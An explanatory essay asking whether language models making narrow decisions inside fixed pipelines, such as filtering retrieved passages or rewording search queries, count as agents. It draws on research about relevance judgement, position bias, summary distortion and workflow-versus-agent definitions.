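# Small Decisions by Language Models in Fixed Pipelines, and Whether They Amount to Agency

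## What does a language model decide inside a fixed pipeline?

A language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text and returns text. Companies build language models into larger programs, where the model does one narrow job at a time. It might reword a question for a search engine, pick a category for a complaint, or mark a document as relevant. The people who wrote the larger program fixed in advance when the model runs and what happens to the text it returns. Such a program is a pipeline, and the judgements the model makes within its steps are small decisions. People disagree about whether a small decision amounts to agency, roughly the capacity to act for a goal, partly because the builders of these systems use the word "agent" in several ways.

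Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 working systems, all called agents. In 16 of them, the developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, sometimes with more than 20 subtasks. One system, which prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The researchers held the interviews in 2025, arranged some through their own contacts, and warn against treating their figures as fixed rates. The interviews still show that serious teams build systems this way and call them agents. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines the term more strictly in its guide *Building effective agents*. It calls systems on predefined paths "workflows" and uses "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process.

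### The model call

A model call is one request to a language model and the text it returns. In the simplest example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the request contains the model's name, a maximum reply length, and the input text. The response contains the reply, the reason the model stopped, and a count of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A developer can leave the model very little to decide. In another example from the same guide, the request contains a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant" and the start of the reply, up to a bracket. The reply is limited to one token, and the model returns the letter C.

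In a pipeline, the input text usually has two parts. The developer writes the instruction (or prompt) once, and the program adds the material for each case. The model has only this text and what it learned in training to work with.

A call to a language model does not change the numerical parameters set in training, so later calls start with no trace of it. Anthropic describes its interface as stateless because, to continue a conversation, a program must resend all of it with every request. The program can include replies the model never gave, and the model will continue from them. A feature still in testing stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers until five minutes after the last request. In both cases, the model appears to remember earlier calls because a program puts stored text back into its input.

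### Orchestration code and retrieval

The orchestration code is the ordinary program around the model calls. It determines the control flow, meaning the order in which steps run, including branches, repeats and when to stop, and it carries text from one step to the next. It can also check a reply before passing it on, for instance by rejecting an empty search query. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) say that every developer must choose whether to put the "control logic" in traditional code that calls a model or let a model drive it. In *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) write a whole system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components, such as search engines, and D is the design that connects them. In a pipeline, people write all of D before anyone uses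 the system.

Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model. A model's parameters contain nothing published after its training or kept in a company's private files, so a program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the input. In the usual setup, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the developer splits the documents into short passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The program converts the query in the same way and selects the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Zaharia and colleagues reported in 2024 that their colleagues at the software company Databricks had found some form of retrieval in 60% of the language-model applications they looked at.

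### The document pipeline

One imaginary program, the document pipeline, can represent many real ones. It answers employees' questions using a company's handbook and notices. Suppose an employee asks whether she can bring her dog to the office.

1. The orchestration code sends her question to the model with an instruction to turn it into a search query. The model returns "pets animals workplace policy". This is the first call.
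2. The code hands the query to a search engine, which returns 20 passages. No model call takes place.
3. For each passage the code makes a separate call. The input holds the question, that one passage, and an instruction to reply "yes" if the passage helps to answer the question and "no" if it does not. These 20 calls form the relevance filter.
4. The code keeps every passage with a "yes" and drops the others.
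5. The code sends the question and all the kept passages to the model, with an instruction to answer from those passages alone, and shows the reply to the employee. This is the last call.

That makes 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 calls for every question, always in the same order. The search uses whatever words the first call returned, and the last call runs even if the filter has dropped everything. In *A Survey on Agent Workflow*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of workflow static, and call a workflow dynamic if its course changes with the model's decisions.

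Each call in the filter also contains nothing about the other passages, so the model cannot wait for a better passage, notice a duplicate or keep the best five. The code can send the 20 requests one by one or all at once without changing the text in any of them.

The path is fixed, but the material passed along it varies. The model marks each of 20 passages yes or no, so the last call may receive any of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) different selections. The developer chose the procedure for selecting passages but did not choose which passages it would select.

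Real systems come close to this design. Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics*, built a pipeline that searches more than 200,000 physics papers. Two search methods list candidate papers, a formula merges the lists, and a small specialised model reorders the merged list. A language model then judges which papers are relevant and writes a short report with references.

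### What the developer fixes and what the model judges

For now, "decide" and "judge" can mean only that the model's output determines something the developer left open. These small decisions differ in what they determine.

Selection determines which material goes on to the next step. In *SKILL-RAG* (2025), a filter that uses the model removes the unhelpful documents, C′, from the retrieved set, C, and the model then answers the question from those that remain, C \ C′. The filter is meant to keep misleading text from affecting the final answer. In the document pipeline, the developer fixed the question put to the model, the two permitted replies, and the consequence of each, but left open what counts as helping. A passage about colleagues with allergies has some bearing on dogs in the office, and the model's reply determines whether it has enough.

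A yes-or-no mark is technically a classification, but developers also use classification to determine what kind of case has come in. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-service program that sorts messages into general questions, refund requests and requests for technical support, and handles each kind differently. The developer chose the categories and wrote the procedure for each. The model decides which category a message belongs in, even when the customer complains of a broken product and also asks for a refund. The document pipeline has no such step. Anthropic adds that an older kind of classifier that isn't a language model can sometimes sort the messages just as well.

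When the model chooses wording, there is no list of permitted replies. The first call in the document pipeline can return any string of words, and the last call can return any answer. The developer can set a purpose, a length and a format, and the code can check the length and format. The search engine receives only the query, so whether the model writes "pets" or "dog" can change which 20 passages it returns, and every later step depends on those passages. In the last call, the model decides what to say first, which passage to give the most weight, and how firm to sound. For example, "no" and "no, except for assistance dogs" may both be fair summaries of the same handbook.

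Material is sufficient if, taken as a whole, it is enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (2024) treats judging this as a labelling task and reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, was accurate on 115 test cases with known labels. The instructions that developers write for this task can be very restrictive. One in *The RAT* (2026), meant for evaluating such systems, requires "Yes" or "No" and forbids any explanation. The one in *MARA* (2026) permits three replies, "Sufficient", "Partially Sufficient" and "Insufficient", and defines each in a line. The middle label covers material that is "missing critical details", and the model has to decide which details are critical.

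*MARA* is not fully a fixed pipeline, because a second prompt has the model write feedback to guide another round of retrieval. In the document pipeline, the model judges whether the passages are sufficient as part of the last call, by either answering or writing that they do not contain an answer. The program ends in both cases, without another round of retrieval.

### A keyword rule and a judgement of relevance

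Programs sorted documents by relevance long before language models existed, and few people would have said those programs decided anything. Suppose the filter in the document pipeline were a rule that kept any passage containing both "dog" and "office". The 20 passages include these two.

- Animals may not enter the premises, with the exception of assistance animals.
- A hot dog stall stands outside the office on Fridays.

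The rule drops the first and keeps the second. A language model given the question will very probably do the reverse. Real keyword methods are subtler than this rule, but they share its weakness. The standard one, BM25, scores a document by how often the query's words appear in it, how rare those words are in the whole collection, and how long the document is. Anyone can recompute the score by counting. Chen and colleagues describe such methods as fully interpretable, but say they fail when the query and the document use different words for the same thing.

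Going by meaning, where a rule only counts, is a weak reason to say that the language model decides, because other stages of a pipeline can go by meaning too. The pipeline of Kumar and Kumar applies BM25 and also compares embeddings, using the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. A small model then reads the query and each paper together and returns a relevance score, before the language model is used. The second and third stages can also match "dog" with "animals", yet hardly anyone says that a cosine decides. The language model also isn't distinctive in handling cases that no person settled in advance, since nobody settled the cosines in advance either.

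The developer instructs the language model in ordinary sentences, as one would a new colleague, leaves a word like "helps" undefined, and can ask for reasons and get them. These features make it natural to say that the model decides, but they are weak evidence that it deliberates. In *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), a model had to say, in separate runs, whether the same text was sufficient to answer a question about Metallica's earnings from its 2004 tour. In one run it called the text insufficient, saying that the text gave only total earnings. In another it called the text sufficient, saying that the text explicitly gave $43.1 million for the tour. Both reasons were fluent, but they contradict each other about what the text contains. The model generates a stated reason as more output in the same call, and that reason may not describe how it reached the verdict.

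Keyword rules also work better in some cases than the contrast suggests. *Sufficient Context* tested for sufficiency by simply checking whether the known right answer appeared somewhere in the text, and this worked surprisingly well. But the check requires the right answer beforehand, so a program that is still looking for the answer can't use it.

### Four questions in the word "agency"

Suppose the filter makes a mistake. The model replies "no" to the passage about animals on the premises, so the code drops it. The last call uses only the remaining passages, and its answer to the employee is that her dog is welcome. Asking whether an agent did this combines at least four questions, which can have different answers.

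Saying "the model decided" leaves out the developer's share in the outcome. The developer chose to have a filter, to ask the model about one passage at a time, and to drop any passage that got a "no". The model's reply then determined whether this passage was kept.

Whether a choice matters is separate from whether an agent made it. The "no" mattered here because the answer depended on that passage, but it might have changed nothing if another passage had repeated the rule. A coin toss can settle which of two applicants gets a job, but nobody considers the coin an agent. A shopper choosing between two identical tins is clearly an agent, even though it makes no difference which one they pick.

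Another question is whether the choice served a goal, and if so, whose. The developer built the filter so that employees would get correct answers. The filter can serve that goal without having any goal of its own, as a sieve does. It is a much stronger claim that the model had the developer's goal in that one call, or had any goal at all.

Someone may also have to answer for the result, such as the developer who wrote the instruction, the company that gave the program to its staff, or the firm that trained the model. Holding one of them responsible does not settle whether the model acted. When a dog bites a visitor, the owner pays for the harm even though the dog bit for its own reasons.

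## How much can these small decisions change the result?

In the office dog example, one wrong "no" from the filter led to a wrong answer. How often that happens depends on how accurate the filter is, how many passages an answer needs, and whether any passages repeat each other.

### Two sums on the document pipeline

Suppose a correct answer needs three particular passages: the general rule on animals, the exception for assistance animals, and a recent notice that narrows the exception. The filter keeps each of them with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All three then reach the last call with probability

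0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

If a filter keeps each needed passage 90% of the time, the last call will be missing at least one passage for 27% of questions that need three. For questions that need five, the figure rises to 41%. Repetition reduces this risk: if two passages state the same rule and either is enough, the filter drops both only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

Independence is an assumption. The code makes the calls separately, but each one gives the same model the same question, and the model may misjudge all three passages if they share some odd phrasing. Whether or not the calls are independent, the probability that the filter keeps all three passages is between 0.7 and 0.9. It is 0.7 if the filter never drops more than one at a time, and 0.9 if it always keeps or drops them together.

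A filter can also favour one side. Suppose an employee asks what colleagues think about dogs in the office, and the search returns 10 passages in favour and 10 against. If the filter keeps 90% of the passages on one side and 70% on the other, 9 and 7 remain on average. The last call receives only the remaining passages, and nothing in its input shows that the search found equal numbers. A summary that gave each of those 16 passages equal space would give one side 56% of the total. That may not matter much, since both sides are still there. But if the best argument on the side with fewer remaining passages appeared in only one of the original 10, the filter has a 30% chance of removing it.

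### How well models judge relevance

The 0.9 in the first sum was also an assumption. The best evidence on the real figure comes from researchers who test search engines. They need labels showing which documents are relevant to which queries, and many now use language models to write these labels instead of people. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes a 2024 challenge in which eight teams produced 42 sets of such labels for one standard test collection.

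*TRUE* (2025), which presents a method for producing these labels, reports agreement with human assessors of about 0.20 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, in line with the results of the challenge. Kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck. Suppose a person and a model each mark 10 of the 20 passages in the document pipeline as relevant, and they agree about 14 of the 20. Luck alone would give agreement on 10, so κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. This is near the top of the range, yet the model has dropped 3 of the 10 passages that the person would have kept. If 0.7 were also the chance of keeping each needed passage, three needed passages would all survive only about a third of the time (0.343). The true figure is probably better than that, because a passage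 that settles the question should be easier to recognise than a borderline one.

People disagree about relevance as well. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that larger models agree with people on yes-or-no labels, the kind a filter needs, about as well as people agree with each other. On finer scales, only the largest commercial models reached that level of agreement. The review also notes that human assessors apply stricter criteria than models do. A lenient filter would lose fewer needed passages than a strict one but would let more misleading text through.

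Agreement figures are much higher when researchers use the labels to rank whole search engines. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites values of 0.8 and above on Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same things. Without ties, a tau of 0.8 means that human labels and model labels put 90% of pairs of search engines in the same order. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reviews similar results and notes that the labels can still differ on a single query and document. Errors about single documents partly cancel out over many queries, so the rankings can still agree. Agreement on single documents is the relevant figure for the document pipeline, because it acts on each label for one employee with one question, without this averaging.

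### The order of the passages

Each call in the filter contains one passage, so the order of the 20 passages cannot affect the model's decisions. To save money, a developer might instead put all 20 into one call and ask the model to rank them, which is called listwise reranking. The order then matters. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) moved the relevant passage to different places in the input of a widely used reranking model and found that its position affected the quality of the ranking. The paper reduced this effect by correcting for position in training and by adding examples in which each passage appeared equally often in every position.

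Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, studied the same problem in systems that recommend products or films. Across several models, datasets and list lengths, they found that reordering the same candidates could change the scores, which of two items ranked higher, and the final list. They also found that consistency and quality don't always go together, so a reranker with good average results may still return a different list when the same candidates are reordered.

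### Machine-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether anything besides content affects how language models choose between human-written and model-written texts. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write new descriptions of the same items. For the products, the models worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. The same five models then saw a human and a machine description of the same item, as if they described two different items, and chose which one to recommend. The researchers presented each pair in both orders.

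To find out whether the machine descriptions were better, Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written each description. The models usually chose the machine version more often than people did.

| Item | Writer of the machine text | Models choosing it | People choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
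| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products and absent for films described by GPT-3.5. The human figures are the weak point, because they come from 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, and the researchers call them preliminary. Poor human writing does not seem to explain the gap. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al* that online sellers often hire professionals to describe products, and that academics put considerable effort into their abstracts.

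*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices in the public data to test whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. After adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was to all the models, and for how often each model chose machine text in general, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often. This difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points. The models appear to share a taste for machine-written text, so replacing a filter's model with another company's might not remove the bias. Żatuchin runs a business that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest.

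In the re-analysis, the order of the two texts also decided the choice for a median of 40% of items, across the 27 sets of choices that recorded position. For those items, the model picked the same position, first or second, even after the two texts swapped places.

It is unclear how far this carries over to the document pipeline. Laurito and colleagues made the models choose between two texts with much the same content, whereas the filter checks whether one passage helps with one question. Żatuchin cites *LLMs are biased evaluators but not biased for retrieval augmented generation* (2025), in which Chen, Jin and colleagues found that models favoured their own text in tasks about style, but not when answering factual questions from retrieved passages. The document pipeline is much closer to the second task.

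### Rewriting the query

The filter can choose only among the passages that the search returns, so it cannot make up for a bad query. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) measured what happens when a model rewords queries for a search engine that compares embeddings. It scored the results with nDCG@10, which is highest when the most relevant documents come first among the top ten. On queries that already matched the documents well, rewriting lowered the score by 9.0%, because the model replaced words that suited the collection with less suitable ones. On queries that matched poorly, rewriting raised the score by 5.1%, because the model put in the standard terms. The researchers also tried to predict from simple features which queries to rewrite. Their method avoided the worst losses but did not reliably score higher than leaving every query unchanged.

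Whether rewriting a query helps depends on the search engine. In *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025), every rewriting technique made the best search model worse on every measure, while weaker models gained from the added context. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) found that methods that consistently helped BM25, the standard keyword score, did not consistently help search engines that had learned to match texts. With a good rewrite, though, BM25 often matched or came close to embedding search on the original queries.

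In the document pipeline, the first call turned a question about a dog into "pets animals workplace policy". If the search engine uses BM25, this rewording may help it find the right passage, since the handbook uses the word "animals" and never "dog". If the search engine compares embeddings, "dog" is already close to "animals", and adding "workplace policy" may bring in passages about working hours. The same wording can therefore help in one pipeline and do harm in another, and the model can't take this into account because its input doesn't specify which kind of search engine will receive the query.

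### Wording the answer

The last call can change the meaning of the passages even when the filter has kept all the right ones. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people without saying how many of them it covered, put a past result into the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, a trial had found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the drug is an effective and safe treatment option for such patients.

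Peters and Chin-Yee asked models to summarise 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalised conclusion. Given a simple request for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B produced 89 summaries with such a conclusion, ChatGPT-4o 65, DeepSeek 46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. The researchers also compared summaries of full medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with medical experts' summaries of the same articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The researchers did not check whether the broader claims were true. They treated any broadening as a fault, which is reasonable if the user asked only for a summary.

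Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for a related fault, changing how certain a claim sounds, in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They asked models to paraphrase single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, to rewrite the research findings as news, and to simplify the radiology findings for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which version sounded more certain. A check with 129 people supported this method, because the model's judgements followed the group's average more closely than a typical person's did, though the people agreed only weakly with each other.

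When the models rewrote research findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the sentences, Gemini 3.5 Flash 70% and GPT-5.4 46%. Gemini 3.5 Flash made half of all the sentences sound more certain, while GPT-5.4 did so for only 15%, so most of its changes made claims sound weaker. Human journalists' versions differed in certainty from 24% of the original findings, but the journalists were writing under other conditions. When the same three models paraphrased radiology sentences, they changed the certainty of 19% to 27% of them. Short extracts may exaggerate the problem. When the researchers gave five mostly smaller models whole abstracts and reports, the models changed 15% to 25% of the claims in the abstracts and 2% to 5% of those in the reports.

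A pipeline with several rewriting steps can make this worse. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. For the research findings, most of the change came in the first round.

The two experiments conflict on whether a better instruction or setting would prevent these changes. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Belem and colleagues found that instructions to preserve the meaning, preserve the certainty and invent nothing together cut the share of changed sentences from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. Setting the model to choose its most probable words reduced overgeneralisation in the first experiment but increased changes in certainty in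 the second. The experiments used different models and measured different faults, so both sets of results may be right. A developer would still have to test an instruction on the pipeline itself.

Summarising can also change a text's tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews, and used GPT-4o mini to label each text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. Most of these changes were to or from neutral. No model switched between positive and negative in more than 4% of its summaries of either kind of text. The models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three small open models, are all old by now.

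A request that seems to concern only style can change the opinion in a text. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 12B was asked to improve posts that people had written on disputed topics, including 400 on feminism. On average, the posts shifted towards support on every topic except atheism, where they shifted towards opposition. The models in this research expressed a positive opinion of atheism when asked directly, so a developer could not have predicted the direction of the shift from that opinion. In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a model were 68.9% more likely to produce a neutral essay than people who wrote without one. Those writers could have changed the text before handing it in, whereas the employee who asks the document pipeline about her dog sees only the finished answer.

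### Does a large effect show an agent?

Many of these experiments measured a single step in isolation on an artificial task, such as choosing between two advertisements or paraphrasing one sentence. In a real pipeline, later steps may correct an error or add to it. The rates also vary so much between models, instructions and kinds of text that none of them gives the error rate of any particular pipeline. To measure that rate, a developer would have to run the pipeline twice on the same questions, changing one decision between runs, and compare the final answers.

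Even then, the comparison would measure only how much the decision mattered. A large effect would not show that an agent made the decision, because the first calculation gives 0.729 for any filter that independently keeps each needed passage nine times out of ten, whether the "yes" comes from a language model, a keyword rule or a random number generator.

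## Is a model an agent if it chooses the next step?

Developers of these systems usually define an agent by who chooses the next step, regardless of how large that step's effects are. Anthropic distinguished workflows from agents this way in *Building effective agents* (December 2024). It called both "agentic systems" because some of its customers used "agent" for fully independent systems and others for programs that follow a set procedure.

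By this definition, the document pipeline is a workflow, because the model's output cannot add a call, skip one or end the run early. Other programs are harder to classify, including some that Anthropic itself lists as workflows.

### Five workflow patterns

Anthropic describes five patterns it often sees in working systems. In one of them, prompt chaining, each call to the model works on the output of the previous call. For example, a program might have the model write an outline, stop if the outline fails to meet certain criteria, and otherwise have the model write the document. The developer chose these steps, and the model chooses the words at each one.

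In parallelisation, the code makes several calls at once and combines the results. The calls may handle different parts of a task or repeat the same task so that the code can count votes. Anthropic gives the example of judging whether a text is inappropriate, using several prompts that each cover a different aspect. The model supplies the votes, and the developer decides how many it takes to block the text. The document pipeline combines this pattern with prompt chaining, since its 20 filter calls run in parallel in the middle of a chain.

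Routing gives the model some control over what happens next. One call classifies the input, and the code then runs the branch for that class. A program can send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a more capable model this way. Suppose the developer of the document pipeline adds a step that sends questions about company rules to the search engine and reports of broken laptops to the IT desk. One word from the model then determines whether the other 22 calls happen. The model's control is still narrow, because the developer wrote both branches and the model picks between them once.

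In the orchestrator-workers pattern, the model divides a task into subtasks in one call, carries them out in further calls, and combines the results. The developer fixes only this sequence, and the model chooses how many subtasks there are and what each one involves. Anthropic recommends the pattern for jobs such as changing a large program, where the number of files to edit depends on the request. It counts the pattern as a workflow, but writes that the subtasks "aren't pre-defined" and that the model sets them "dynamically", a word Anthropic also uses to define agents.

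In the last pattern, evaluator-optimiser, one call produces a draft and another criticises it, in a loop. In one of Anthropic's examples, a program searches for information over several rounds, and the evaluating model decides whether another search is worthwhile. The model therefore helps decide when to stop, which it never does in the document pipeline.

Control over the next step is thus a matter of degree. A model may choose only the branch, the number of steps or the stopping point, while an agent in Anthropic's sense chooses all three over many turns. *Workflow vs. Agent*, an undated post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also treats the difference between the two as a spectrum. It suggests calling a system scripted if someone reading the code could list every branch and stopping condition in advance. By that rule, routing is scripted but orchestrator-workers is not, because in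 orchestrator-workers the model makes up the subtasks during the run.

Since the code shows what controls the steps, an outsider can partly assess a system without running it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the orchestration code against a set of categories as a cheaper and less risky alternative to watching an agent at work.

### How the companies' definitions differ

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents in nearly the same way as Anthropic. It excludes applications that use a language model without letting it control how the workflow runs, such as simple chatbots and programs that label a text as positive or negative. An agent must also recognise when the work is complete, and be able to stop and return control to the user if something fails. The document pipeline does not meet these conditions either.

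OpenAI and Anthropic classify routing differently. OpenAI's guide includes a "triage agent" that reads a customer's message and passes the conversation to an agent for sales, orders or technical support. Anthropic would call that step routing and count it as part of a workflow. One technical difference is that OpenAI's triage agent transfers the conversation by calling a tool, and the specialist agent then takes over. In both cases, though, a model picks a department from a list that a developer wrote.

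OpenAI also uses "agent" and "workflow" differently elsewhere. *Building agents* defines an agent as an AI system with instructions, guardrails and access to tools for acting on a user's behalf, but does not mention who chooses the steps. In *Agent Builder*, a workflow is a combination of agents, tools and control-flow logic, so agents are parts of workflows rather than an alternative to them.

Anthropic has changed its emphasis since 2024. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) leaned towards a simpler definition of agents as language models that use tools in a loop on their own. In February 2026, for a study of how people use agents, Anthropic counted as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. It wanted a definition that it could apply to real data. Anthropic receives its customers' requests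 separately and says it cannot reliably tell which ones belong to the same piece of work. It also knows little about how customers build their systems. Applying the 2024 definition requires that knowledge, because the path the system follows is in the customer's code.

Anthropic still uses the older distinction in a later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, which contrasts predefined code paths with agents that keep control of their own decisions. A product can therefore count as an agent under one Anthropic document but not under another.

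### Counting the options

It might seem that an agent simply has more options than a model inside a pipeline. But the filter in the document pipeline has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible selections. Compare an agent that can search the handbook, search the notices or open a document, and that picks one of these three tools on each of five turns. It has 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences. If it may also stop after any turn from the first to the fifth, it has

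3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363.

The filter has nearly 3,000 times as many. These figures leave out the text the agent writes into each tool call, which could be almost anything. But including that text would not distinguish the two systems, because the first call in the document pipeline can also return any query.

All of the filter's million possible selections lead to the same next step with different material, while the agent's 363 possible sequences change what the program does, in what order and for how long. The agent also picks its second tool after reading the result of the first, whereas each filter call receives no information about the other 19.

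This is a difference between the two programs, but less clearly a difference between two models. Suppose the developer adds a line to the document pipeline so that every "yes" from the filter triggers an extra call to summarise that passage. A run now takes between 22 and 42 calls, depending on the model's replies. Yet each filter call has the same input as before and returns the same word. If choosing the next step made the model an agent, the model would have become one because the developer edited a different part of the program. It makes more sense to apply the test to the whole system than to the model.

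Simple mechanisms can also choose the next step. A keyword rule can send every message containing "refund" to the refunds department, and a random number generator can pick one of three tools five times in a row. Few people would call either an agent, so choosing the next step is not enough to make something an agent.

Choosing the next step may not be necessary for agency either. Someone who inspects parts on an assembly line does not choose which part arrives or what happens to it afterwards, but is plainly an agent. A defender of the test could answer that the inspector can stop the line, complain or go home, and so has choices outside the procedure. The filter has no such choices. It can return something other than "yes" or "no", but the program would not treat this as a refusal.

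### How errors and plans build up

The better argument for the test is that when a model chooses steps, each choice affects which choices come later. Suppose an agent gets the question about the office dog. It searches the notices and finds one that refers to an annex on animals, so it searches for the annex, opens it and stops. The search for the annex was useful only because the agent could then open it. A sequence like this can amount to a plan, but a single filter call cannot contain one, because nothing the model does in that call affects what it will be asked next.

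Mistakes can build up in the same way. If the agent wrongly concludes that the notice settles the question, it stops without opening the annex. In the document pipeline, a wrong "no" loses one passage, but the model still judges the other 19. Anthropic warns developers about such "compounding errors" and recommends testing agents extensively in a closed environment.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that language models are unsuitable for controlling the order of steps because they produce output by sampling, which means drawing words at random according to probabilities the model has calculated. When the output determines the next step, the program's path is also random. In their example, a program must fetch and summarise eight web pages and then write a report. Three lines of ordinary code can visit every page exactly once, but a model controlling the steps might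 fetch one page twice, leave out another or write the report too early.

If each choice is right with probability p, and the choices are independent, the chance that all n choices are right is pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 50, that is about 0.61. A better model raises p, but the chance still falls as the task gets longer.

The calculation ignores that an agent may notice and correct a mistake when it reads the results of its actions. If it corrects nine mistakes in ten before they do harm, the effective value of p is 0.999, and the chance of finishing 50 steps correctly is about 0.95. Qi and colleagues answer that each attempted correction is also a sampled decision, so it lowers the error rate without guaranteeing a correct result. That is true, but for many tasks a low error rate matters more than a guarantee.

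The probabilities of getting each decision right also multiply in a fixed pipeline, so the filter is less likely to keep every needed passage when an answer needs more of them. A fixed path still guarantees that every required step runs and that the number of model calls stays within a known limit.

### The COBOL experiment

Measuring how much control over the steps matters in practice requires comparing two systems that differ only in that control. Lwin and Kumar (2026) set out to do this in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*. They had language models translate programs from COBOL, an old programming language, into Python, a modern one. Many banks and governments still depend on COBOL, but few programmers now know it well.

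In the fixed version, ordinary code applied the model's edits, checked the result and ran the tests, always in the same order. The model wrote the translation but did not select tools, start a retry or decide when to finish. In the model-controlled version, the model did those three things as well. Both versions used the same models, prompts, source programs and time limits, and the same six tools for reading, writing and listing files, fetching web pages, running commands and managing versions of the code.

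The programs came from a public test suite with 382 COBOL programs, averaging about 1,200 lines each in the set that the researchers evaluated. Each program comes with tests whose correct results are known, so the researchers could check whether the Python version behaved like the original. They ran each translation repeatedly and used four measures:

- Accuracy is the average share of tests on which the translation gives the same output as the original.
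- Success rate is the share of runs in which the translation runs without errors and passes every test.
- Low mark is the accuracy at the 5th percentile, so that only about 5% of a program's runs do worse.
- Worst tenth is the average accuracy in the worst 10% of a program's runs.

| Model | Control of steps | Accuracy | Success rate | Low mark | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
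| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 96.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 93.4% |

Fixed control gave slightly higher accuracy for every model, and slightly better results in the worst runs. Model control gave a higher success rate for every model, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract includes the accuracy and worst-run results but leaves out the success rate, which makes fixed control look better than it does in the full results.

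The two measures can disagree because a run that passes 95% of its tests counts as 0.95 towards average accuracy but adds nothing to the success rate. If every successful run has an accuracy of 100%, the table implies that unsuccessful runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 65% under fixed control and 56% under model control. The averages were about 66% and 43% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and 70% and 55% with Grok Code Fast 1. Models in control of the steps produced perfect translations more often, but their failed translations passed a smaller share of tests on average. This fits the view that an agent can both repair its mistakes and compound them, though the experiment did not trace individual mistakes.

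The clearest difference was in cost. For the more complex groups of programs, model control often used between 1.75 and 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, while fixed control used about 400,000 to 700,000. In the most expensive group, the researchers estimated that a successful translation cost over $140 with model control and about $40 with fixed control.

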